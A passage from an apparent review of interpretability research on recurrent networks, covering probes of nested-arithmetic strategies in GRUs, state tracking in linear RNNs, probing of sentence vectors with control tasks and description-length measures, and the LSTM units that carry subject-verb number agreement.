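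Both descriptions are correct but incomplete. In a left-branching sum, the cumulative strategy restores a saved mode at each closing bracket, but that mode is always plus, because every bracket opened before any minus sign. A network can get the same result by resetting to plus, or by following the crude rule of using only the operator just before each numeral. In a right-branching sum, all the brackets close after the last numeral, so the saved modes don't affect the result. But the network must flip its mode at every minus sign and keep the new mode until the next one. The crude rule would give the right sign to the first two of nine numerals and, on average, to half of the others, or 61 per cent in all.

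The pattern would make sense if the GRU had learned something between the two, with a mode that depends too much on recent operators and retains too little about earlier ones. A wrong mode affects the result more in a right-branching sum, where it reverses the sign of every later numeral until another mistake corrects it, than in a left-branching sum, where it lasts only until the next closing bracket. The study did not test this explanation.

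Some of the misfit also has a simpler explanation, which is that the GRU's answers were much less accurate on right-branching sums. The cumulative total at the last symbol is the correct answer, so a probe can hardly find it in the state of a network that got the sum wrong. A better comparison would use only right-branching sums that the network solved, and test whether a probe could read the total at each step.

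### Does beating one rival establish a strategy?

Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. The evidence for a rough match is good, but it comes from one network, the best of the 20 GRUs, and from comparing only two candidate strategies.

A third candidate would do as well on the same probes. The network could compute the sign of each numeral as it arrived and store the signed numbers separately, as 8, −5, 7 and 2 in the worked example. Fifteen units have room for nine such numbers. The network would never compute a running total, but a linear probe could get one by adding the stored numbers, and the output layer could do the same at the end.

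*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) examines this problem in language models. If a state holds only traces of the inputs, a probe can combine them and appear to find a computed value. When Merin gave language models bare additions, a standard probe read both numbers from the state with 96 to 100 per cent accuracy. Merin therefore compares each probe with a second one that sees only the inputs, and counts only how much better the first one does. Another test uses pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, to check whether the state follows a + b in one and a − b in the other.

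In the arithmetic language, a linear probe could not predict the answer well from copies of the numerals alone. Each numeral after the first is as likely to count negatively as positively, so the best linear guess uses only the first numeral, and its correlation with the answer to a nine-numeral sum is about 0.33. To reach the observed 0.95, the network must have combined numbers with operators, though it need not have kept a single running total. The study reports no baseline from an untrained GRU.

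An intervention could distinguish the two original strategies. In the worked example, just after the 7, the cumulative total is 10 and the recursive result is −2. A researcher could shift the hidden state so that the probe for one of these values reads 4 higher, then let the network read the remaining symbols. If the network uses the cumulative total, raising it should change the answer from 12 to 16. If it uses the recursive result, raising that from −2 to 2 should lower the answer to 8, because the network will subtract this bracket from 8. If the answer barely moves, the network was using neither. The study did not include such a test, but work on singular and plural subjects soon did.

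Even a successful intervention can be consistent with several explanations. A network that stored signed numbers separately would also answer 16. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same problem more generally. In its experiments, several different algorithms matched the causal behaviour of one network. The usual remedy is to look for a point where the candidate explanations predict different internal values. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) does this for transformers that track how a series of moves rearranges three objects. Of the six possible arrangements, three require an even number of swaps and three require an odd number. In one type of model, a probe on the early layers gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the model had computed only whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Another type of model showed no such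 stage.

Tests of whether a model uses a value can also be inconclusive. Merin looked for the unwritten intermediate value a + b in a small language model, Ouro-1.4B, as it solved problems with a third number. A signal for this value did track the operation, but it made up less than 1 per cent of the variation left after removing the copied inputs and the answer. Exchanging the signal between two problems changed the answer in 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random exchange, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses it. The method did detect use in a larger model that had written out an intermediate digit, where exchanging the part of the state that held the digit changed the final result in 81 per cent of pairs.

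### Nested tasks without a running total

Nested addition and subtraction can be solved by keeping a running total, because a minus sign in front of a bracket only reverses the signs inside it. This method does not work with multiplication. In 3 + ((1 + 2) × 4), the running total would be 6 after the 2, but the multiplication applies only to the 3 that came from (1 + 2). The reader has to keep the first 3 separate from the contents of the bracket, as the recursive strategy does.

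*DeltaProduct* (2025) describes a version of a common test for recurrent models, in which the model reads an expression with plus, minus, times and brackets and gives the remainder when the result is divided by 5. Random guessing is right one time in five. Researchers often run this test alongside a version without brackets and alongside parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity requires the same bookkeeping as tracking whether to add or subtract the next number in a right-branching sum, because that mode flips at every minus sign.

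Mamba's update cannot flip the sign of the old state, because it multiplies that state by A_t, which is always positive. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that linear recurrent models with only positive multipliers and limited numerical precision cannot solve parity for strings of every length, however many layers they have. A model that can multiply its state by −1 can solve parity with a single number as the state.

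In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) instead let the input rotate pairs of numbers in the state, so that half a turn reverses their signs. They trained models on sequences of up to 160 symbols and tested them on sequences of 256. On their scoring scale, 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
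| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative multipliers | 100.00 | 99.25 | 93.50 |

Without the input-dependent rotation, Mamba-3 fell to 0.72 on the bracketed task, so the rotation is essential to its score. The length of the training sequences probably matters too. When *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* trained models on sequences of at most 40 symbols, the best of them, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, scored only 26 on the same scale. An LSTM variant with a nonlinear update scored 18, although its developers had reported 57. These scores measure final answers, which a model might reach by storing a separate result for each open bracket or by some shortcut that works for the amount of nesting in the test. Finding out would require probes like those used on the GRU.

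Older gated networks are still good at tracking a state when nothing is nested. In *M²RNN* (2026), a GRU trained on sequences of 128 moves that rearrange three objects stayed at least 99.5 per cent accurate on sequences of up to 512 moves. Nesting is harder. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets of a single kind in sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. With at most two levels of nesting, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks were always right. With up to twelve levels, the LSTMs averaged 82.1 per cent and the simple networks 92.7 per cent, although LSTMs usually do better. This task requires only counting the open brackets, not storing intermediate results.

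*ListOps* (2018) requires a model to keep the state of every open operation. Its expressions take the maximum, minimum or median of a list, or the last digit of its sum, and the items can themselves be lists. If a model has read "the maximum of 2 and the minimum of 9", it cannot yet combine the 9 with the 2, because a later number may still lower the inner minimum.

Pert and colleagues trained LSTMs on a million such expressions, with at most three levels of nesting, nine items per list and 40 symbols. On test expressions with the same limits on nesting and list size but up to 80 symbols, the LSTMs' average accuracy was 65.9 per cent. It fell to 44.9 per cent on expressions with up to five levels, but these could also be up to 200 symbols long. Two other tests separate depth from length better, because both allowed up to 14 items per list and 200 symbols. The LSTMs scored 62.7 per cent on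 the one with at most three levels and 48.1 per cent on the one with at most five. Two kinds of tree-structured network scored 79.1 per cent on the shallower of these tests, but only 51.6 and 53.1 per cent on the deeper one.

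## What a sentence vector keeps, and what a probe's score proves

Researchers know what value a network should have reached after each symbol in an arithmetic expression, but a sentence has no such running value, so work on sentences began with more basic properties. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a probe could recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from an LSTM's final hidden state, which serves as a single vector for the whole sentence.

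### Length, words and order

Adi and colleagues trained their LSTMs as autoencoders on a million Wikipedia sentences. An encoder LSTM reads each sentence, and a decoder LSTM learns to reproduce it from the encoder's final state. After training, they discarded the decoder, froze the encoder, and trained probes with one hidden layer on its sentence vectors, which contained between 100 and 1,000 numbers each.

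The length probe predicted which of eight ranges the sentence's length fell in, from 5–8 words to 34–70 words. The word-content probe received the sentence vector and the vector of a single word, and predicted whether that word was in the sentence. For the "no" examples, the researchers used words from the "yes" examples of other sentences, so the probe could not succeed by learning which words usually had the answer "yes". The order probe received two words from the sentence and predicted which came first.

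With enough dimensions, the LSTM vectors gave 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on length, compared with 20.1 per cent for always guessing the most common range. Accuracy on order rose with the size of the vector and reached 91 per cent at 1,000 dimensions, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy on word content peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell, although the decoder reproduced sentences better at 1,000 than at any smaller size. Adi and colleagues suspect that the larger decoder had learned enough about likely word sequences to fill in words that the encoder no longer represented clearly. Word-content accuracy also fell roughly linearly as sentences got longer. These figures show the encoders at their best, because the probing sentences came from the encoders' training data.

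The researchers' baseline averaged the word vectors of each sentence. Averaging discards word order and keeps no count of the words, yet probes trained on the averages scored 45 to 65 per cent on length and 70 per cent on order. On word content, averages of 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin.

The result for length has a statistical explanation. Suppose a sentence has N words whose vectors are independent, and each of the d entries in a vector has mean 0 and variance σ². Each entry of the average then has variance σ²/N, so for the norm of the average (its distance from zero):

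```
expected squared norm = d σ² / N
```

The norm therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and a probe can estimate the length from it. The estimate is best for short sentences, because adding three words to a five-word sentence reduces the norm by about 21 per cent, while adding three to a 30-word sentence reduces it by only 5 per cent. To rule out the possibility that the probe relied on words typical of long sentences, Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, and the accuracy hardly fell.

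The averaged vectors' score on order comes from the tendency of some English words to precede others. A probe that saw only the two words, without any sentence vector, came within about three points of that score. The LSTM score dropped much further without the sentence vector, so the LSTM vector does record order. When the researchers shuffled each sentence into nonsense, the averaged vectors fell to chance on order, while the LSTM vectors did almost as well as before on all three properties.

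How an encoder is trained also affects what it keeps. Adi and colleagues tested skip-thought vectors, which come from a GRU trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it reads. A probe predicted sentence length from these vectors with 82.1 per cent accuracy on normal sentences, about the same as for the autoencoders, but with only 68.2 per cent accuracy on shuffled sentences.

### Ten properties, with and without training

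Length and order are surface properties. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) extended the method to ten properties, including syntax and some aspects of meaning. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from novels and trained each probe on 100,000 of them.

Two of the three encoders that Conneau and colleagues tested were bidirectional LSTMs, which combine one LSTM that reads the sentence forwards with another that reads it backwards. The first uses the final states of both LSTMs as the sentence vector. The second uses the highest value that each unit reached anywhere in the sentence. They trained each encoder in seven ways, such as on translating English into French, and also tested an untrained version with random starting weights. All versions received the same pretrained word vectors. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

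| Property | Majority guess | Averaged word vectors | Final states, untrained | Final states, translation | Highest values, untrained | Highest values, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (six ranges) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 28.5 | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
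| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 89.5 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| One noun or verb replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
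| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

An LSTM trained on translation scores 89.7 per cent on subject number, but an untrained one scores 84.7, so the first score alone is weak evidence that the LSTM learned grammar from translation. The untrained LSTM's word vectors already carry number and tense, and its random weights pass on traces of them. A probe for tense can also usually succeed without finding the main verb, because in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most other verbs in the sentence. The corresponding figure for subject number is 75.9 per cent.

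The untrained score measures how much memory the architecture provides before any learning. Compared with that score, training added 47 points for length, 15 for object number, and only 3 for tense in the final states. The untrained network's final states were at chance on swapped neighbours, so the trained network's 62.3 per cent must come from training. Training can also make information harder to read. With the highest-value vectors, translation training reduced the score on word identity from 88.8 to 58.3 per cent.

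The final states are a fairer test of memory than the highest-value vector. That vector draws on every position in the sentence, so it can contain information about a word even if the LSTM has lost it by the end. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the two untrained results for word identity, 88.8 and 43.8 per cent.

The strangest row is the one for replaced words, where a probe on the untrained network's highest-value vectors detects a replaced noun or verb 73.3 per cent of the time. Six of the seven training tasks leave this figure almost unchanged. Conneau and colleagues attributed it to biases in the architecture but could not say which ones. The probe might also be using some cue left by the way they altered the sentences. Without the untrained baseline, the 73.2 per cent after training on translation would look like evidence that the network had learned which words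 fit together.

Two other results show how a score can mislead. An autoencoder had learned to reproduce its input, yet a probe of its final states scored only 23.3 per cent on word identity, about half the score for an untrained encoder. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stored the words in a form the probe could not easily read. An encoder trained to write out syntax trees reached 95.1 per cent on subject number, even though only about 88 per cent of the labels were correct. The same parser had produced both the labels and the encoder's training trees, so the encoder had learned to copy the parser's mistakes.

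*Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders*, by Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues, compared transformers with ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs, on most of these tasks in seven languages. The transformers scored close to zero on word identity in every language, and ELMo did much better. The researchers conclude that recurrent processing retains surface properties better. However, they averaged ELMo's states over all the words, while for BERT, one of the transformers, they used the state of a single special token. The averaging may account for much of the difference, because probes already identify words very well from plain averages of word vectors.

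### Random labels as a control

An untrained network is a check on the encoder. The probe needs a separate check because it might learn the answers by itself. For example, if a probe trained to predict parts of speech can identify the current word from the hidden state, it can learn a list in which "dog" is a noun and "walk" is a verb. It will then usually be right without using anything the network has computed about the sentence.

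Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can learn such a list. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabelled the whole corpus accordingly. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. The hidden states cannot contain a rule for these labels, so a probe can only predict them by memorising the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define:

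```
selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels
```

They applied it to the first LSTM layer of ELMo, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real labels, but it can also memorise nearly everything. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not consistently help, but a very small hidden layer did. Even the linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of the random labels, so a simple probe can also memorise a lot.

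Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's layers differently. The same linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6 from its second, and 96.3 from an untrained bidirectional LSTM that received ELMo's word representations. The second layer's small lead over the untrained network is little evidence that it learned about parts of speech, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned about context.

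A control task gives only indirect evidence of memorisation. It measures how much a probe could memorise, not how much it did memorise when trained on the real labels. A large probe with low selectivity may still have used a genuine pattern in the states.

### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs instead of limiting the probe. In its setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, a receiver has only the states, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and less than 0.02 bits when p is 0.99.

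The receiver does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count as well. In the version called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in S blocks. The first t₁ labels go without any model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both parties then train identical probes on these labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

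```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | their hidden states)
    summed over i = 1, …, S − 1
```

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the states have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe learns it from a few examples, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode. If the probe has to memorise the labels, those in every block with new words take many bits.

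A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

```
L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σ log₂ p_θ(label | hidden state) ]
```

The two parties agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe β given α, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from β. A simple probe needs few bits for the first term because its β stays close to α.

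Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a two-layer probe on 950,000 words. Encoding the labels without a model would take more than 5,000 kilobits. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word representations before any LSTM processes them.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real labels (kilobits) | Online code, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
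| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the code for the random labels is much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational code gave similar results. Training with it also removed unneeded units from the probe, and far fewer units remained for the real labels than for the random ones.

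The method also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and compared the first LSTM layer of this model with that of the trained one. For parts of speech, on a larger corpus, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with training and 95.7 per cent without. The online code was 192 kilobits with training, 294 without, and 462 for layer 0, so random recurrent weights alone give about 60 per cent of the saving that comes from context. For labelling phrases by type, the corresponding codes were 570, 1,081 and 1,149 kilobits, and the random weights gave only about 12 per cent of the saving. A random mixture of neighbouring words apparently helps a good deal with parts of speech, but much less with phrase types.

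### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question the purpose of restricting probes at all. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a state R carries about a label T, the natural quantity is the mutual information:

```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. No probe can have an average cross-entropy loss below H(T | R), so H(T) minus the probe's average loss is a lower bound on the information the state carries about the label. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, saying that a probe has "learned the task" is no different from saying that the state contains the answer.

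The next step undermines the whole exercise. The network computes its states from the sentence S, and processing can lose information but cannot add any:

```
I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)
```

If no two sentences lead to the same states, the states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. This is true whether or not training taught the network any syntax, so a perfect probe would measure a property of the language rather than of the network.

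Pimentel and colleagues also reject the control task, because its ideal solution is a pure lookup table. Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a great deal of memorising. Instead, they measure the information in the states and subtract what remains when each state is replaced with a fixed vector for its word. They tried this on multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's states gave more information than ordinary word vectors in only five of them, and the gain in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical relations between words, there was a gain in every language, but it was at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

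Some of the estimated gains were negative, for example −0.06 bits in Basque. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's states determine the word. The estimates fell below zero because the probes had limited data and could not extract all the information in the states. So in practice, even this method partly measures how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. They mention Voita and Titov's view that a state is better if a probe can learn from it easily.

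The toy GRU described earlier shows why both quantities matter. In exact arithmetic, its number v contains the entire input history, yet a linear probe cannot reliably recover anything before the latest input. Anyone who objects that v is a perfect record is right about the information it contains, but this does little to show what the rest of a network could do with that information.

For transformers, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption that different sentences produce different states. With random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of giving exactly the same state at the last token. The paper also reports no identical states in billions of tests on six language models. The state therefore identifies the prompt. For GPT-2, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden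 States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing that prompt efficiently.

The proof does not cover recurrent networks, and it treats the weights and states as exact real numbers. In practice, a recurrent state stores a limited number of bits, so it must lose information once the input is long enough. Pimentel and colleagues' inequality still holds for a recurrent network, but the equality, which makes probing look pointless, holds only while the state can store the whole input. It is therefore meaningful to ask how much of a long input the network keeps, and researchers have since tested this on Mamba by reconstructing whole passages.

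### Properties that the task does not need

A good probe score could still be useful if networks stored only what their tasks required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They trained one set of encoders on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, and probed both for tense using sentences in the past and the present. They did the same with subjects and objects, keeping only singular ones.

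The table shows the results for the final states of a bidirectional LSTM, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property held constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| Subject number | 81.5 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
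| Object number | 72.7 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 62.0 |

Holding the property constant barely changes the probe's scores, but the choice of starting word vectors changes them a lot. This suggests that much of what the probe detects comes from the text used to pretrain the word vectors. Memorised words cannot explain the scores, because the verbs and nouns that carried the label in the probe's test sentences did not carry it in its training sentences.

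The control is imperfect because some sentences in the "past" dataset may have been in the present tense. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with automatic rules that agreed with the benchmark's tense labels 89 per cent of the time. A second experiment avoids this problem. They trained an LSTM to judge whether two made-up strings of the letters a, b and c began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a c into half the strings at random, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance.

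The result also depended on the size of the hidden state. Accuracy on the main task stayed about the same with states of 10 to 600 units, but the c was harder to recover from the smaller ones. A network with spare capacity may not need to discard what it has read. This is consistent with the high scores of untrained encoders, which have not learned to discard anything. A good probe score from a 15-unit network is therefore better evidence of what the task requires than the same score from a network with thousands of units.

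Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one about what a network relies on. They see a use for successful probes when someone will feed the sentence vectors into another system, because what the vectors contain then matters regardless of why they contain it.

### Replies and current practice

Several later papers tried to fix these measurements. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that a researcher can game accuracy or simplicity if either is the only criterion, so it treats probing as a trade-off between the two. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier on the model's states. In the paper's other tests, this method had the least capacity to learn a task by itself.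 Yet it reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. If the paper is right, the model's states also help with random labels, presumably because they make each word easy to identify, so the control score does not measure the probe alone.

Researchers still use the control task despite this criticism. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it for part-of-speech probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. Researchers also use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

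Newer probes sometimes need different controls. Many studies of language models now compute a direction by subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set, with no classifier to train. Such a probe has little capacity to memorise, so selectivity is less relevant. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore compares these directions with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels. The two controls differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages. A single random comparison could be misleading, so the paper compares each result with the spread of its control.

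*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with entirely random weights. The title refers to a similar artefact in a brain-scanning study, where a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends comparing a probe's score with scores from the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network, rather than with guessing. If B copies all score lower than the trained network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is below 0.05 with 20 copies. When the paper applied such a test to standard probing analyses, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker.

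Comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one is a particularly demanding test for recurrent networks, because a random one retains so much of its input. On subject number, a trained encoder would have to beat the roughly 85 per cent scored by Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A higher score would show only that training made the property easier to read, not that the network uses it.

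Intervening on the hidden state, which researchers tried on LSTMs as early as 2018, directly tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that interventions have problems too. If a network has several routes to the same output, removing one may not change the output because another compensates, and some methods of matching a network's internals to a proposed algorithm can find a match even in a random network.

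## Tracking singular and plural across a sentence

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but does not determine its form. A model that reads the sentence word by word must remember the number of "keys" (whether it is singular or plural) through three more words, without replacing it with the number of "cabinet". Linguists call this matching between subject and verb "agreement". They call a noun like "cabinet" an "attractor" because it sometimes leads people to say "is" by mistake.

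Agreement is a convenient test of memory because the network has to carry only one bit, singular or plural, and the researcher knows which word supplies it and which word depends on it. The basic test doesn't require a probe. The researcher runs the language model on the words before the verb and checks whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when the subject is plural. Guessing would be right half the time.

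### From Elman's network to nonsense sentences

Simple recurrent networks could already track singular and plural on a small scale. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes a network that Elman presented in 1991. In sentences such as "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the network predicted only plural verbs at the position of "feed", despite the singular "Fred chases" in between.

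In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested LSTMs on sentences from Wikipedia. According to the 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language*, LSTMs trained specifically on grammatical targets such as the verb's number were almost perfect when there was no attractor. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse, with an error rate of 6.78 per cent, and fell further behind as the number of attractors grew.

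A model can sometimes choose the right verb without using grammar. For example, "dogs" often comes shortly before "bark" and rarely before "barks". To exclude such cues, Gulordava and colleagues (2018) also used nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random words of the same grammatical type. They released their LSTM, which was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. It has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Two teams then studied how it keeps track of grammatical number, one mainly with probes and the other mainly by removing single units.

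### A probe trained at one word and tested at another

In 2018, the first team, which included two of the researchers from the arithmetic study, examined whether the LSTM stores grammatical number in the same form from subject to verb. Training a new probe at each word cannot answer this question, because all the probes could score well while each uses a different set of units.

The team therefore used a temporal generalisation matrix, a method from neuroscience. The researcher trains a separate probe on the states at each step and tests each one on the states at every step. The score of a probe trained at step i and tested at step j goes in row i and column j, so a stretch of seven words gives 49 scores.

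Suppose a network stores grammatical number in one unit for the first three words and in another unit for the last four. Every probe scores 100 per cent at the word where it was trained, but a probe trained on one of the first three words scores only 50 per cent on the last four, and vice versa. The matrix then contains two separate blocks of high scores. If the code never changed, all the scores in the matrix would be high.

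The LSTM's matrix showed that the network encodes number very differently at the beginning and end of the stretch from subject to verb, but uses a relatively stable code through the words in between.

The team also looked at sentences where the LSTM gave the wrong verb a higher probability. In these, the probes tended to predict the wrong number as early as the subject. The attractor came three words later, so it could not have caused these early errors.

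### Correcting the state at the subject

Next, the team used the probes to change the state. They trained four, one each for the hidden state and the cell state of both layers. They then ran the LSTM on the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, paused it just after the subject, and moved each state slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a linear probe that gives "plural" a probability of p = σ(w · h + b), the correction is:

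```
h_new = h + η (y − p) w
```

Here y is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and the team set η to 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives p = 0.3, the correction adds 0.35w to the state. If the probe gives p = 0.95, the correction adds only 0.025w, so it barely changes states that the probe already classifies correctly. After the correction, the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

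The correction raised accuracy on the verb from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent for the original sentences, removing a third of the errors, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent for the nonsense ones, removing a sixth. It barely affected how well the LSTM predicted words in general. Probes at later words also read the grammatical number more accurately, in some cases by a growing margin. The number became easier to read from the gates too, although the correction had not changed them directly.

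This is good evidence that the LSTM uses at least part of the information the probes decode, since a push in a random direction would probably not favour the correct verb. The push is less useful for improving a language model, because someone has to supply the correct grammatical number for each sentence, and most of the errors remained. The push may have been too small, the probe may have found only part of the direction that the LSTM uses, or some errors may arise after the subject.

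*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a newer intervention for transformers, from GPT-2 to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It flips the sign of the last token state's component along a single axis for grammatical number. The method first checks that the model is likely to produce "is", "are", "was" or "were", and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. It then makes a small trial push, measures the change in the model's preference for singular or plural verbs, and calculates the push needed to just reverse that preference. This does not require the correct answer, but it acts where the model chooses the verb, so it does not test memory as a correction at the subject does.

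### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of the LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the agreement test. They filled templates such as "The boy near the car greets the guy" from short lists of words, producing 600 sentences for each combination of template and number. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means that removing the unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

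| Words before the verb | Intact LSTM | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

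Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance on sentences with a conflicting attractor. When the subject and verb are adjacent, the LSTM can handle agreement without either unit. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings also held for LSTMs with other random starting weights and training settings.

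On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. That test set mixes many kinds of sentence, and it may be that few of them depend on unit 988. A researcher who used only natural sentences could therefore have missed its role.

### What the gates do at each word

An LSTM unit's forget gate scales its old content and its input gate scales the new. Lakretz and colleagues first worked out how these gates would have to behave to carry a number past an attractor, then plotted the actual values. In "The boys near the car greet the guy", the ideal behaviour of the plural unit, 776, is as follows:

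```
boys:             c = 0 × (old content) + 1 × (−1)  = −1
near, the, car:   c = 1 × (−1) + 0 × (new content)  = −1
```

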